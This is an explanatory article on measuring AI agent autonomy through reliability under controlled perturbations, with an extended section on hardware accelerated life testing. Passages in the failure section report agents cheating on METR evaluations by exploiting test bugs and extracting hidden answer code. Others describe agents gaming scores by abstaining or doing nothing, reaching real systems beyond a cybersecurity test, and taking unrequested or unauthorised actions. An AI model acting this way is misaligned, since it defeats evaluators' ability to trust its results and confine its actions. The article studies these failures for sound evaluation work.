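# Measuring AI agent autonomy as reliability under controlled environmental variation

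## What would it mean to measure autonomy by tolerance of changed conditions?

An AI agent is an AI model with software that lets it act in many steps, calling tools, editing files or using websites and continuing from the results. Autonomy has several competing senses, the plainest being how far the agent carries a task through without a human's help or approval. One proposal for measuring autonomy numerically borrows from reliability engineering, which estimates how often and when machines fail. A tester keeps the task the same, changes the agent's surroundings by controlled amounts, and records how much change the agent tolerates before it fails more often. An agent that tolerates more change is rated as more autonomous.

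### A booking agent and its surroundings

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes a widely used test of agents that change airline bookings, built around a simulated airline with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A second language model plays the customer and makes a request, such as switching to a different flight. The agent has to find out what the customer wants, check the airline's written policy, and look up and change the reservation using thirteen functions that read or write the airline's database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the single correct final state and checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task called for. The database is better evidence than the agent's own account because an agent can write that a flight is booked when no reservation exists, as Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for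 AI agents* points out.

Suppose the agent handles these requests correctly for weeks. Then the airline updates its systems, and dates arrive as "Jan 15, 2025" instead of "2025-01-15". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses almost this case. A human clerk would hardly notice the change, but an agent that relies on the old format may search the wrong day. Or a flight search times out, and the agent treats the error as an answer and tells the customer that no seats are left. In both cases the customer wants the same thing as before, and the airline can still provide it.

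A perturbation is a deliberate change to the wording, tools or surroundings that leaves the task the same and solvable. Its graded strength is called the stress level. For tool faults, the natural scale is the share of calls that the tester makes fail, which Rabanser and colleagues set at 20%. Format changes have no such scale, so the team defined three presets. The mild preset only renames data fields. The medium preset also rewrites dates and times and wraps the database's replies in an extra layer. The severe preset adds abbreviations, rearranged structure and irrelevant text.

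An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that passes the model inputs, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating both together. For example, whether a timed-out search causes a booking to fail may depend on whether the scaffold retries the search. A tolerance figure therefore applies only to a particular combination of model and scaffold, and a developer who changes the scaffold has to measure again.

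The airline also has to state the agent's operating envelope, the engineering term for the range of tasks, users, tools and conditions in which it claims the agent is reliable. For the booking agent, the envelope might cover domestic flights, customers writing in English, the current version of the database, and up to one in fifty tool calls failing. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that evidence about a system stays valid only while those conditions remain materially unchanged. On that view, the old evidence is no longer valid after the date format changes, unless the envelope stated beforehand already covered the new format.

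### Reliability, survival and hazard

Engineers use "reliable" more narrowly than in everyday speech, where a reliable agent is one that usually works. ASTM's *Standard Guide for General Reliability* defines reliability as the probability that a system will fulfil a function after a specified duration or amount of usage, under specified conditions. A claim about an agent's reliability must therefore specify the function, the period and the conditions. "The booking agent is 99% reliable" specifies none of them. A complete claim would be "The agent has a 99% chance of handling its next 20 change requests correctly, on the current database, with at most 2% of tool calls failing", provided "correctly" has been defined.

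Reliability differs from quality because it covers a period of time. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the statistical methods handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, compares quality to a snapshot at the start of a product's life and reliability to a motion picture of its daily operation. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the engineers' definition of reliability fits agents as it stands. It assumes a clear notion of failure, a known mix of demands and a bounded set of conditions, and they think nobody has yet settled any of these for agents that may encounter arbitrary web pages, tools and instructions. They offer their own measures as a working substitute in the meantime.

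The period need not be clock time, since an agent that sits idle overnight shows little about its reliability. Exposure is the amount of operation over which a tester counts failures, and Pan and colleagues mention miles, task-hours and tool calls as possible units. Ten failures in a hundred bookings is a much worse record than ten in ten thousand, though the count is the same. Pan and colleagues give an example using 479 occasions when self-driving cars from four companies dropped out of autonomous mode on Californian roads. Ranking the companies by raw count gives a different order from ranking them by events per mile.

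Two functions describe how failures arrive as exposure builds up. The survival function R(t) is the probability that no failure has occurred by exposure t. It starts at 1 and can only fall. The hazard rate h(t) is the chance of failing in the next small unit of exposure, given no failure so far. NIST likens it to the reading on a car's speedometer, which gives the speed at this instant and may be different at the next. Either function determines the other:

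h(t) = −R′(t) / R(t), and R(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du).

The simplest case is a constant hazard λ, which gives R(t) = exp(−λt). A booking agent with a hazard of 0.001 per tool call has about a 90% chance of completing 100 calls without a failure, 50% for about 693 calls, and 37% for 1,000. Its chance of failing on the next call is the same whether it has just started or has already survived 500 calls. Manufactured goods behave roughly like this for most of their lives. According to NIST, their hazard is high at first while defective units fail, stays flat for a long period, and rises again as parts wear out. Toby Ord suggested a constant hazard for AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), measuring exposure by how long a human would take to do the task. The rationale is that any step in a task can end the attempt, and longer tasks have more steps.

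### At least one success, or all of them

Agents give different results on different runs of the same task, so evaluators run each task several times and summarise the runs with one of two measures. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits work such as programming, where automatic tests can pick out the good attempt. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced it for work such as customer service, where every attempt reaches a customer.

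If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and pass^k = pᵏ.

An agent that succeeds on 90% of independent attempts has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5), but only a 59% chance of succeeding on all five (pass^5). The agent looks nearly perfect by pass@5 and too unreliable to leave unsupervised by pass^5. Over 20 attempts, pass^k drops to 12%.

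In practice nobody knows p, and raising an observed success rate to the fifth power overestimates pass^5 on average. Yao and colleagues avoid this bias by counting combinations. If a task is run n times with c successes, their estimate is the share of all groups of k runs that contain no failure. This share is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With nine successes in ten runs, there are 252 ways to choose five runs, and 126 of them exclude the failed run, so the estimate for pass^5 is 50%. The figure for the whole test is the average of these estimates over the tasks.

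The formula pᵏ assumes that runs of a given task are independent, but success rates can also differ between tasks. Imagine 100 booking tasks with an average success rate of 90%. If the agent has a 90% chance of success on each run of every task, pass^5 is 59%. If it always solves 90 of the tasks and never solves the other ten, pass^5 is 90%, because repeating a task never changes the result. A 90% average is therefore compatible with any pass^5 between those figures. Real agents show much of the second pattern. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of repeated runs collected by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In 83% of cases, all of an agent's runs at a task had the same result, compared with about 60% expected under independence.

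In reliability terms, pass^k is a survival function with exposure counted in runs. In the first version of the 100 tasks, the hazard is 10% on every run. In the second, it is 10% on the first run and zero afterward, because only tasks the agent always solves remain. The average hazard in the second version falls even though the agent's chance of success on each task stays the same. The same effect complicates Ord's suggestion. By 2026 Ord had changed position and concluded that agents' hazard probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao proves that the plots of success against task length behind this conclusion cannot establish it, because a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant hazard, can produce the same declining curve. Constant hazard is therefore a convenient starting assumption for agents but has not been established.

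### The proposal

Before the test begins, the tester fixes the tasks, the operating envelope, the definition of failure, the amount of exposure in each run, a scale of stress s that starts at zero, and a limit L on acceptable failure. F(s) is the failure rate at stress level s, which in the simplest version is the share of runs that fail. In the language of survival, it is 1 − R(t) at a fixed exposure t, with the stress held at s. The agent's tolerance is then

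s* = the largest s at which F(s) ≤ L,

with the added condition that F stays within L at every lower level too, in case the failure rate dips and rises again. If the agent exceeds the limit even at s = 0, it has no tolerance to report.

In a hypothetical test, two booking agents face the same tasks while the tester makes a growing share of their tool calls fail.

| Share of tool calls failing (s) | Agent A: runs that fail | Agent B: runs that fail |
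|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 3% | 4% |
| 20% | 5% | 12% |
| 30% | 9% | 30% |

With a limit of 5%, A's tolerance is 20% and B's is 10%. These are the highest levels tested at which each agent passes, so A's true tolerance is between 20% and 30%. An ordinary benchmark would provide only the top row, where B is the better agent. With a limit of 1%, B passes when no stress is applied but A fails, so a tester who set the limit after seeing the results could determine which agent wins.

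Evaluators also need to commit early to a unit of exposure, such as a tool call or a run. Agents tend to retry after a fault, which adds calls to the run and makes the failure rate per call differ from the rate per run. In *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), one type of agent made an average of 1.2 extra tool calls per fault, and another made 1.8.

In these terms, a benchmark score is 1 − F(0), a single measurement in one fixed environment. Rabanser and colleagues describe the usual practice as reporting one accuracy figure from one run, with the database layout and tools held fixed. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan compare this to stress-testing a car once in perfect weather. Repeating the runs and reporting pass^k improves the measurement but does not test the agent under changed conditions. In τ-bench, the customer's instructions and the workings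 of the database stay the same from run to run, so attempts differ only because of random variation in what the two models write.

Gupta has already proposed something close to the tolerance measure. ReliabilityBench defines a surface R(k, ε, λ), the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts when the tester rewords the task with strength ε and injects tool faults with strength λ. It also defines a "critical threshold", the point at which that probability drops below an acceptable level. The experiments tested only a few points on the surface, using 20 tasks with two attempts each, three strengths of rewording, and two strengths of faults, one of which was zero. Testing two fault strengths can show that an agent handles one and not the other, but hardly where between them it starts to fail. Gupta presents the surface as a measure of readiness for production use and does not claim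 that it measures autonomy.

To support that further claim, the proposal needs a definition of failure that different testers would apply consistently. This is harder than the database check suggests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off. The proposal also needs a scale of stress on which 20% is harder for the agent than 10%, and on which testers can compare a level of reworded requests with a level of failed tool calls. Finally, the results have to carry over to ordinary use, as they do in accelerated life tests, where engineers strain a product harder than any customer would to see failures sooner.

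Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working alone. That makes reliability a condition for granting an agent autonomy. The proposal goes further and treats tolerance of changed conditions as a measure of autonomy itself. It therefore has to account for a booking agent that handles every date format and time-out while a human approves each change it makes.

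## What counts as a failure when an agent works alone?

Every measure described so far, from pass^k to tolerance, requires someone to label each run a success or a failure. Suppose that in 100 runs under normal conditions, a booking agent completes 60 properly, fails 20, and gets the right result in the other 20 in a way the airline forbids. Its failure rate is 40% if the tester counts the forbidden runs as failures, 25% if the tester drops them, and 20% if the tester counts them as successes. If the limit is 30%, the agent passes the unstressed test under the last two rules, but under the first it exceeds the limit before any stress is applied, so it has no tolerance to report.

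### One evaluation, three results

METR (2026) ran into this problem in June, when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol before release. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested on the same type of scaffold. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task rules out, instead of solving the task as intended. Some of the agent's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. On another task, the agent extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

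| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

All three rows come from the same set of runs. On several long tasks, dropping the runs with cheating left METR with no data. Long tasks provide much of the information about where success falls to one half. Without them, the estimate is so imprecise that its upper end is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new results, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

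The first row is the right one for measuring reliability, because the user asked for work done within certain rules and did not receive it. Someone measuring the model's capability might object to that row, because an agent that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly.

That rule depends on catching the cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, which several people then review, but any cheating this process misses counts as a success. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's work, METR judged in an earlier report that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can influence how often agents cheat. A tester therefore has to state the rules in the task before counting a breach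 against the agent.

### Wrong results and wrong answer keys

A wrong final result is the most obvious kind of failure, and a program can detect it easily by comparing the airline's database with an answer key that records the correct final state. If the key is wrong, the program can misjudge the result. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists corrections to 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, based on a manual review. In one task, the key required the agent to send a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the airline's policy allows this only when the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither. In another, the key allowed a new booking with no checked bags but not the same booking with three free ones, which the policy also permitted. *SABER* also reports that 31 of the 50 customer instructions lacked necessary detail.

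These errors limited the achievable score on the airline tasks to roughly 70%. In a tolerance test with a 5% failure limit, a flawless agent would fail about 30% of the time before any stress was applied, so the test could not report a tolerance for it. Wrong answer keys can also change which agent looks best. GPT-5 scored lowest of three models on the original airline tasks (45.3%) and highest on the corrected version (78.9%). Some of that gain may come from clearer instructions, since the revision changed both the instructions and the keys.

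Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 airline tasks without known errors. They point out that an error in the answer key also distorts measures of an agent's confidence, because an agent that is sure of a right answer looks overconfident when that answer is scored as wrong.

Some of the corrections are open to dispute. In one task, a customer claims that the airline has already approved a cancellation by phone. The original answer key had the agent look up the booking without changing it, while the corrected key has the agent cancel it. An airline worried about fraud might prefer the original key.

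An answer key can also be correct but too narrow. Many programming benchmarks run automatic tests on an agent's code, and code that passes them may still be unusable. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects and passed the tests written by the projects' developers 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 attempts as whole pieces of work, including four that had passed, and judged that none could go into the project without changes. None of the four passing attempts included adequate tests, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that repairing each of these four would take 26 minutes on average, compared with the average of 1.3 hours the original developers had needed for a whole task.

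METR (2026) made a larger comparison in March, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. Four of the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of those that had passed the automatic tests. On average, success rates were 24 percentage points lower under their review than under the tests. METR adjusted both figures for inconsistency among the reviewers, who accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had adopted. METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because the agents had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments.

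Reviewing the whole work comes closer to what a user wants, but it is harder to repeat. A tolerance test compares failure rates at neighbouring stress levels. If reviewers reject a third of acceptable work, they could hide a difference of a few percentage points unless the tester adds many more runs.

### Right results by the wrong route

If an agent reads another passenger's private details before making the correct change, the database still ends up as it should, so a check of the final state would count the run as a success. Pan and colleagues therefore hold that a definition of failure must cover unacceptable processes as well as incorrect outcomes. These processes include policy violations, unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools.

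*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents a benchmark of 201 tasks that sets traps of this kind. In one, a user asks the agent to move a review meeting to 11am, and some of the attendees are from outside the company. Sending them new invitations that the user did not ask for counts as a violation, even if the meeting ends up at the right time. Other users might have expected the agent to tell everyone. Testers have to settle such cases in writing before the first run, or their decisions will depend on which agent they are judging.

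Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a reasoning failure. There is a good argument for this. A booking agent might misread a fare code and conclude that a ticket is refundable, when it is refundable for some other reason. That customer gets the right refund, but the next customer with the same fare code may not. However, it is hard to find out how the agent reached its answer. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning a model writes down can be an after-the-fact justification. The written reasoning therefore cannot prove whether the agent reasoned soundly or got the right answer by luck. Testers can record unsound reasoning as a warning sign but keep it out of the main failure count, which would otherwise depend on a judgement that nobody can yet check well.

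### Four levels of failure

To diagnose failures, Pan and colleagues sort them into four levels according to where they arise. Applied to the booking agent, the levels look like this:

| Level | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical component | The model, its data or a tool produces an error | The model misreads the new date format |
| Operational loop | The agent skips a check, relies on old information, retries without limit or asks for help too late | It repeats a payment after every time-out and charges the customer three times |
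| Agentic conduct | The agent exceeds its authority or breaks rules on honesty, privacy, safety or oversight | It grants a refund that only a supervisor may approve |
| Network and governance | Several agents, or the people overseeing them, work together badly | One agent summarises the request for another and leaves out "only if the change is free" |

The middle two levels are easy to confuse. The operational loop level covers whether the agent carried out its checks and stopped when it should have, and the conduct level covers whether its resulting actions stayed within its permissions.

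A serious incident can involve all four levels. Pan and colleagues give the example of cybersecurity tests in which agents reached real systems outside the test. In such a case, the agent finds a network route out, continues past the intended boundary, and affects systems it has no authority to touch, while weak oversight of the test lets this happen. Adding up the failures at each level would count this incident four times. It works better to count the incident once and then label it with the levels involved.

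The proposed tolerance test can miss unsafe actions. Pan and colleagues place sensitivity to perturbations and tool faults at the first two levels, component and loop, and unsafe actions at the second and third. A tester who only renames data fields and makes tool calls fail is therefore testing mainly for component and loop failures. An agent could handle every time-out correctly and still grant refunds without permission.

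### Asking for help, giving up and running out of time

Sometimes an agent should stop. Pan and colleagues propose that a system has behaved reliably if it detects a gap in its reasoning and then abstains or passes the case to a human instead of inventing an answer. In the benchmark from *Task Success Is Not Enough*, for example, a user asks the agent to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email", but Alice has sent two messages with that subject. Forwarding either one without asking counts as a violation. Of the benchmark's 201 tasks, 45 are ambiguous.

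If handing a request to a human counts as success, an agent could look reliable by abstaining often. Suppose one agent gets 60 of 100 requests right and 40 wrong. A more cautious agent of equal skill hands over 35 of the 40 requests it would have got wrong and 25 of the 60 it would have got right. It completes 35 requests correctly, fails five, and leaves 60 to a human. Its failure rate is 5% if handovers count as successes and 65% if they count as failures. In a tolerance test, this distortion grows with the stress level, because an agent can respond to each added fault by handing over more work. An agent that handed over everything would pass at every stress level despite having no autonomy.

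Some existing tests reward inaction. *Veritas* (2026), a study of the programs that check agents' work, examined τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. On 24 of the airline tasks, the reference solution changes nothing in the database, and the checker cannot distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent does nothing. (The number matches the 24 faulty answer keys only by coincidence.) On 72 tasks from two other benchmarks, doing nothing always failed. Running a do-nothing agent through a test is an easy way to find out how much of a score an agent can get by doing nothing.

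Pan and colleagues' rule covers only justified abstention, which answers the objection in principle, but someone still has to judge each case. This is easier for ambiguous requests, such as the one about Alice's email, because the tester knows beforehand that the agent should ask. Perturbations are harder to judge. An agent may have good reason to give up even though the task is by definition still solvable, because it does not know that the next search will work. When 30% of its tool calls are failing, an airline may well want the agent to call a person. The safest course is to report completed, failed and handed-over runs separately, and to set a limit on handovers as well as on failures.

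It also matters whom the agent asks. Asking a customer which flight they prefer is part of a booking agent's job, while asking a supervisor to approve the change is human help. Asking the customer to confirm an action falls somewhere between. When Cuadron and colleagues had a simulated customer confirm each action that would change a record, one agent's success rate on the corrected airline tasks rose from 58.0% to 68.7%. The confirmations interrupted about one turn in six. An evaluator who counted only failures would credit the whole improvement to the agent, although in real use a person would now be approving its most consequential actions.

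Time and cost limits require a similar decision. If the customer's flight leaves in an hour, an agent that takes two hours has failed. But stopping a run just to save the evaluator money shows only that the agent had not failed yet. Cuadron and colleagues ended every run after 30 turns. METR also limits its runs, but it checks afterward whether the agent was allowed enough tokens, the small units of text that models read and write.

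### How much harm a failure does

A failure rate treats a wrong seat and a wrongly cancelled family holiday as one failure each. To take harm into account, Pan and colleagues and Rabanser and colleagues both use a standard formula from risk analysis:

risk = P(violation) × E[severity | violation].

A violation is a breach of a stated constraint, such as changing a booking without checking the customer's identity. Rabanser and colleagues weight low, medium and high severity at 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and score each run by its worst violation. The second term is the average of these scores across runs that contain a violation.

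This risk figure should be reported with the failure rate because the two count different events. An agent that wrongly tells a customer that no flights are available has failed but may not have broken a constraint, while one that makes the change the customer wanted without checking their identity has broken a constraint. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint and leave it out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% could still score well on average.

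The risk formula is also an average, so it can hide the same thing. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of runs has a risk of 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, and so does an agent with high-severity violations in 1% of runs (0.01 × 1 = 0.01). Few airlines would consider the two equally safe. These weights treat even the worst disaster as only four times as serious as a minor slip, whereas Pan and colleagues observe that most agent failures are benign and some are catastrophic.

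A tester could deal with this by giving severe violations their own, much lower limit in the tolerance test. Checking that limit would take far more runs, since an event that happens once in 10,000 bookings will probably not appear in a test of a few hundred.

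## How do engineers predict ordinary failures from tests under stress?

Hardware engineers have long had to predict failures too rare to show up in a practical test. In *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, Escobar and Meeker (2006) give the example of a communications satellite, whose builders may have eight months to test components that must work for 10 or 15 years. Hardly any good component will fail in that time. Engineers usually run accelerated life tests, using failures under harsher conditions to estimate how long the product would last in normal use. Pan and colleagues propose applying the method to AI systems, with reworded queries and injected errors instead of heat and voltage.

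### Too few failures

A very reliable product rarely fails, so testing it produces little evidence of how reliable it is, which NIST describes as a paradox. The precision of an estimated failure rate depends on the number of failures, not the number of units tested, so five failures among ten units are more informative than two among a thousand. Memory chips have failure rates of a few parts per million per thousand hours. At ten per million, a test of 1,000 chips for 1,000 hours has about a 1% chance of producing any failures. Semiconductor makers therefore rely on accelerated tests, according to a NASA guideline.

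The gentlest way to speed up a test is to use the product more often. One washing machine bearing has a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. At 16 loads a day, the median falls to about ten months. This works only if the bearing survives the same number of loads at the faster pace. A toaster that never cools between slices may wear out after fewer slices, and some photocopier parts last for more copies when the machine prints faster.

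Some products, such as satellite components that already run day and night, have no idle time to cut from a test, so engineers raise the stress instead, usually temperature, humidity, voltage or pressure.

### The Weibull distribution

Units of the same design fail at different times even under identical conditions, so engineers need a formula for the spread of lifetimes. A constant hazard is too simple for anything that wears out. The Weibull distribution allows the hazard to fall, stay level or rise:

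R(t) = exp(−(t/α)^β), and h(t) = (β/α)(t/α)^(β−1).

The characteristic life α is the age by which 63% of units have failed. The shape β determines how the hazard changes with age.

| Shape | Hazard as a unit ages | Example: effect of doubling the age | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| β below 1 | Falls | At β = 0.5, the hazard drops by 29% | Defective units fail early, leaving the sound ones |
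| β equal to 1 | Stays constant | No change | Random events, such as cosmic rays |
| β above 1 | Rises | At β = 3, the hazard quadruples | Wear |

In an example from NIST, the lifetime of a car's fuel pump follows a Weibull distribution with a shape of 1.5 and a characteristic life of 8,000 hours, and a typical driver runs the pump for 800 hours a year. About 3% of pumps fail in the first year and 30% within five years. An engineer who saw only the first year and assumed a constant hazard would forecast 15% within five years.

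Engineers also have a theoretical reason to use the Weibull distribution, because it describes products that fail as soon as the weakest of many similar parts gives way. The main alternative is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the lifetime follows a bell curve. With a small sample, it is often hard to tell which fits better.

### Stress as a faster clock

The simplest link between a stress test and normal use is the accelerated failure time model. It assumes that stress makes every unit age faster by the same factor, the acceleration factor AF:

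life in normal use = AF × life under stress.

The survival function at time t under stress then equals the survival function at time AF × t in normal use. For a Weibull distribution, stress therefore divides α by AF and leaves β unchanged. If the fuel pumps aged ten times as fast in a test, their characteristic life would fall from 8,000 hours to 800, and 30% would fail within 400 hours instead of 4,000.

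Engineers can check part of this assumption by comparing the distributions of lifetimes at two temperatures. If their shapes clearly differ, no single factor can convert one set of lifetimes into the other. The assumption fails for some products. In metal fatigue, lifetimes typically vary less at high stress than at low stress, and Escobar and Meeker warn that ignoring this can make parts look more durable at low stress than they are.

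### Temperature and voltage

For heat, engineers usually calculate the acceleration factor from the Arrhenius relation, which the chemist Svante Arrhenius found in the late 1800s by observing how temperature affects chemical reactions:

AF = exp[(Eₐ/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)].

Both temperatures are in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15), and 1/k is about 11,605 when energy is in electronvolts (eV). Eₐ is the activation energy, roughly the energy barrier a reaction must overcome. A higher barrier makes the reaction more sensitive to heat. Eₐ depends on the material and how it fails, and NIST gives a typical range from 0.3 or 0.4 eV up to 1.5 eV.

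Suppose a component has an activation energy of 0.7 eV and normally runs at 55°C, and engineers test it at 125°C. These temperatures are 328.15 and 398.15 kelvin, and the difference between their reciprocals is 0.000536. Multiplying that difference by 11,605 and by 0.7 gives 4.35, and exp(4.35) is about 78. So 1,000 hours of testing represent about 78,000 hours of normal use, or almost nine years. If 2% of the components fail in those 1,000 hours, engineers forecast that 2% will fail in the first nine years of use.

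The result is very sensitive to the activation energy. At 0.6 eV the acceleration factor is 42, so the same 1,000 hours of testing would represent less than five years of normal use. At 0.8 eV the factor is 145, and those hours would represent more than sixteen years.

For voltage and pressure, engineers often use the inverse power relation:

AF = (V_test / V_use)^n.

Escobar and Meeker apply the inverse power law to a new insulation for electrical generators, designed for 120 volts per millimetre. Engineers tested 15 samples at each of five levels from 170 to 220 volts per millimetre. After 6,480 hours, 39 of the 75 samples were still working, including all 15 at the lowest level. The estimated exponent n was 9, which implies that the insulation lasts about 23 times as long at 120 volts per millimetre as at 170. That factor would be about 11 if n were 7, and about 46 if n were 11.

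### A test from start to finish

An engineer who already knows the acceleration factor can test at a single high stress level. Otherwise, the engineer has to test at several levels to learn how lifetime changes with stress. In a worked example from NIST, an engineer wants to predict what share of components will fail within 100,000 hours at 25°C. The engineer divides 175 units among three temperatures and runs each group for up to 1,000 hours.

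| Test temperature | Units | Failures | Estimated median life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85°C | 100 | 5 | 3,530 hours |
| 105°C | 50 | 35 | 611 hours |
| 125°C | 25 | 24 | 204 hours |

The coolest group is the largest because the smallest share of it will fail. Before using the data, the engineer examines the failed units to confirm that they all failed in the same way. The engineer then fits a distribution, here the lognormal, to each group and checks that the spread of lifetimes is similar at all three temperatures. The fit includes the 111 survivors, although the engineer knows only that they last longer than the test.

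The engineer then fits the Arrhenius relation across the groups. The relation is a straight line on a graph of the logarithm of median life against 1/T, and the line's slope gives the activation energy, here 0.81 eV. Extending the line to 25°C gives a median life of about 507,000 hours, or 58 years. Given the spread estimated from the test, 1.4% of components should fail within 100,000 hours.

NIST also analyses the same data by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed results most probable. This gives a slightly higher activation energy, 0.86 eV, but lowers the forecast share of failures from 1.4% to 0.3%. The two methods' estimates differ most for the 85°C group, which is the closest to normal use and had only five failures. Maximum likelihood puts that group's median life at about 7,270 hours, twice the figure in the table.

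### Constant stress and step-stress

In a constant-stress test like this one, each unit stays at one stress level. In a step-stress test, the engineer raises the level at set times until enough units fail. A step-stress test is useful when nobody knows beforehand which level will cause failures in a reasonable time.

Step-stress results are harder to interpret, because a unit that fails at the top level has already aged at the lower ones. Engineers commonly assume that the ageing adds up. For the component with an activation energy of 0.7 eV, 1,000 hours at 85°C equal about 8,000 hours of use at 55°C, and a further 500 hours at 125°C equal about 39,000. A unit that fails at that point has aged as much as it would in about 47,000 hours of use. The sum is wrong if the earlier heat changed how the material responds to the later heat. Constant-stress tests avoid this assumption, but engineers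 have to choose suitable levels in advance.

### Tests that only look for weak points

Engineers use some stress tests to find out what breaks, not to predict lifetimes. In a highly accelerated life test (HALT), they expose a product to extreme combinations of conditions, such as rapid temperature changes and vibration. They trace each failure to its cause and judge whether the same failure could happen in normal use. If it could, they change the design or the manufacturing process.

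A highly accelerated life test (HALT) does not give a failure rate. There is no established way to convert its results to normal use, and engineers fix the faults they find, so the product that goes on sale differs from the one that broke. *More Pitfalls of Accelerated Tests* (Meeker et al., 2013) lists predicting a product's life from a HALT as a common mistake.

The judgement about normal use matters because extreme stress can break things that would otherwise never fail. Wayne Nelson, who wrote a standard textbook on accelerated testing, calls tests under such stress "elephant tests". His textbook describes a company that spent heavily to remove a fault that only the test's high stress could cause.

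### When the forecast is valid

A test meant to predict lifetimes must produce the same kind of failure that occurs in normal use. Escobar and Meeker describe a study of light-emitting diodes (LEDs) that did not meet this requirement. Engineers tested the LEDs at two levels of current and six of temperature to predict their life at 20°C and 20 milliamps. An LED counted as failed when its light dropped to 60% of the initial output. None dimmed that much during the test, so the analysts extended each unit's dimming curve to estimate when it would.

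At the harshest setting, 130°C and 40 milliamps, the LEDs began to fail in a new way. When the engineers included those results, the model predicted physically impossible lifetimes for normal use, so they dropped that setting and fitted the model again. The problem was obvious here because the predictions were impossible, but a new failure mechanism could also shift a forecast by a factor of three without making it look wrong.

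High stress can also mislead when every failure mechanism in the test occurs in normal use, because stress speeds up each mechanism by a different factor. For example, a component used at 55°C might fail by corrosion, typically after 100,000 hours, or by the slow movement of metal atoms, typically after 1,000,000 hours. If the activation energies are 0.4 eV for corrosion and 1.0 eV for metal movement, a test at 125°C speeds up corrosion by a factor of 12 and metal movement by a factor of 500. The typical lifetimes fall to 8,300 hours for corrosion and 2,000 hours for metal movement, so most units in the test fail from metal movement. An engineer who multiplies their lifetimes by 500 forecasts 1,000,000 hours, but in normal use corrosion typically destroys the component after 100,000 hours.

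NIST therefore recommends analysing each failure mechanism separately. This is difficult for a complete product with many parts, and Meeker and colleagues list accelerated life tests of whole systems as a pitfall.

The relation between life and stress also needs support from outside the test, preferably from physical or chemical knowledge of how the product fails, or otherwise from long experience with similar products. Escobar and Meeker show how much the choice of relation can matter in a test of metal springs. They estimated that 10% of the springs would fail by 900 million compressions under a power relation between life and the depth of compression, but by 84 million under an exponential relation. The data fitted the power relation better but could not rule out the exponential one. The engineers favoured the power relation because of their experience with similar materials that failed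 in the same way. A cautious designer could still plan for the lower figure.

Finally, the test levels should be as close to normal use as the schedule allows. Escobar and Meeker quote the reliability engineer R. A. Evans, who considered acceleration factors of 10 reasonable but called much larger ones "figments of the imagination". By that standard, the factor of 78 in the example above is already doubtful. In NIST's three-temperature example, an activation energy of 0.81 eV implies a factor of about 2,700 between 125°C and 25°C, and about 190 between 85°C and 25°C.

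Evans's limit is too strict for some well-studied mechanisms. NIST describes routine checks of microchips that use acceleration factors of several hundred to several thousand, established by earlier tests. For an unfamiliar mechanism, a good fit to the test data is weak evidence for such a large factor. In NIST's example, the Arrhenius relation passed a statistical test of fit, but the two methods of fitting it gave forecasts that differed almost fivefold. Testing closer to 25°C would narrow that gap, but fewer units would fail, so the engineer would need more units or more time.

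## What happens to agents when their surroundings are changed on purpose?

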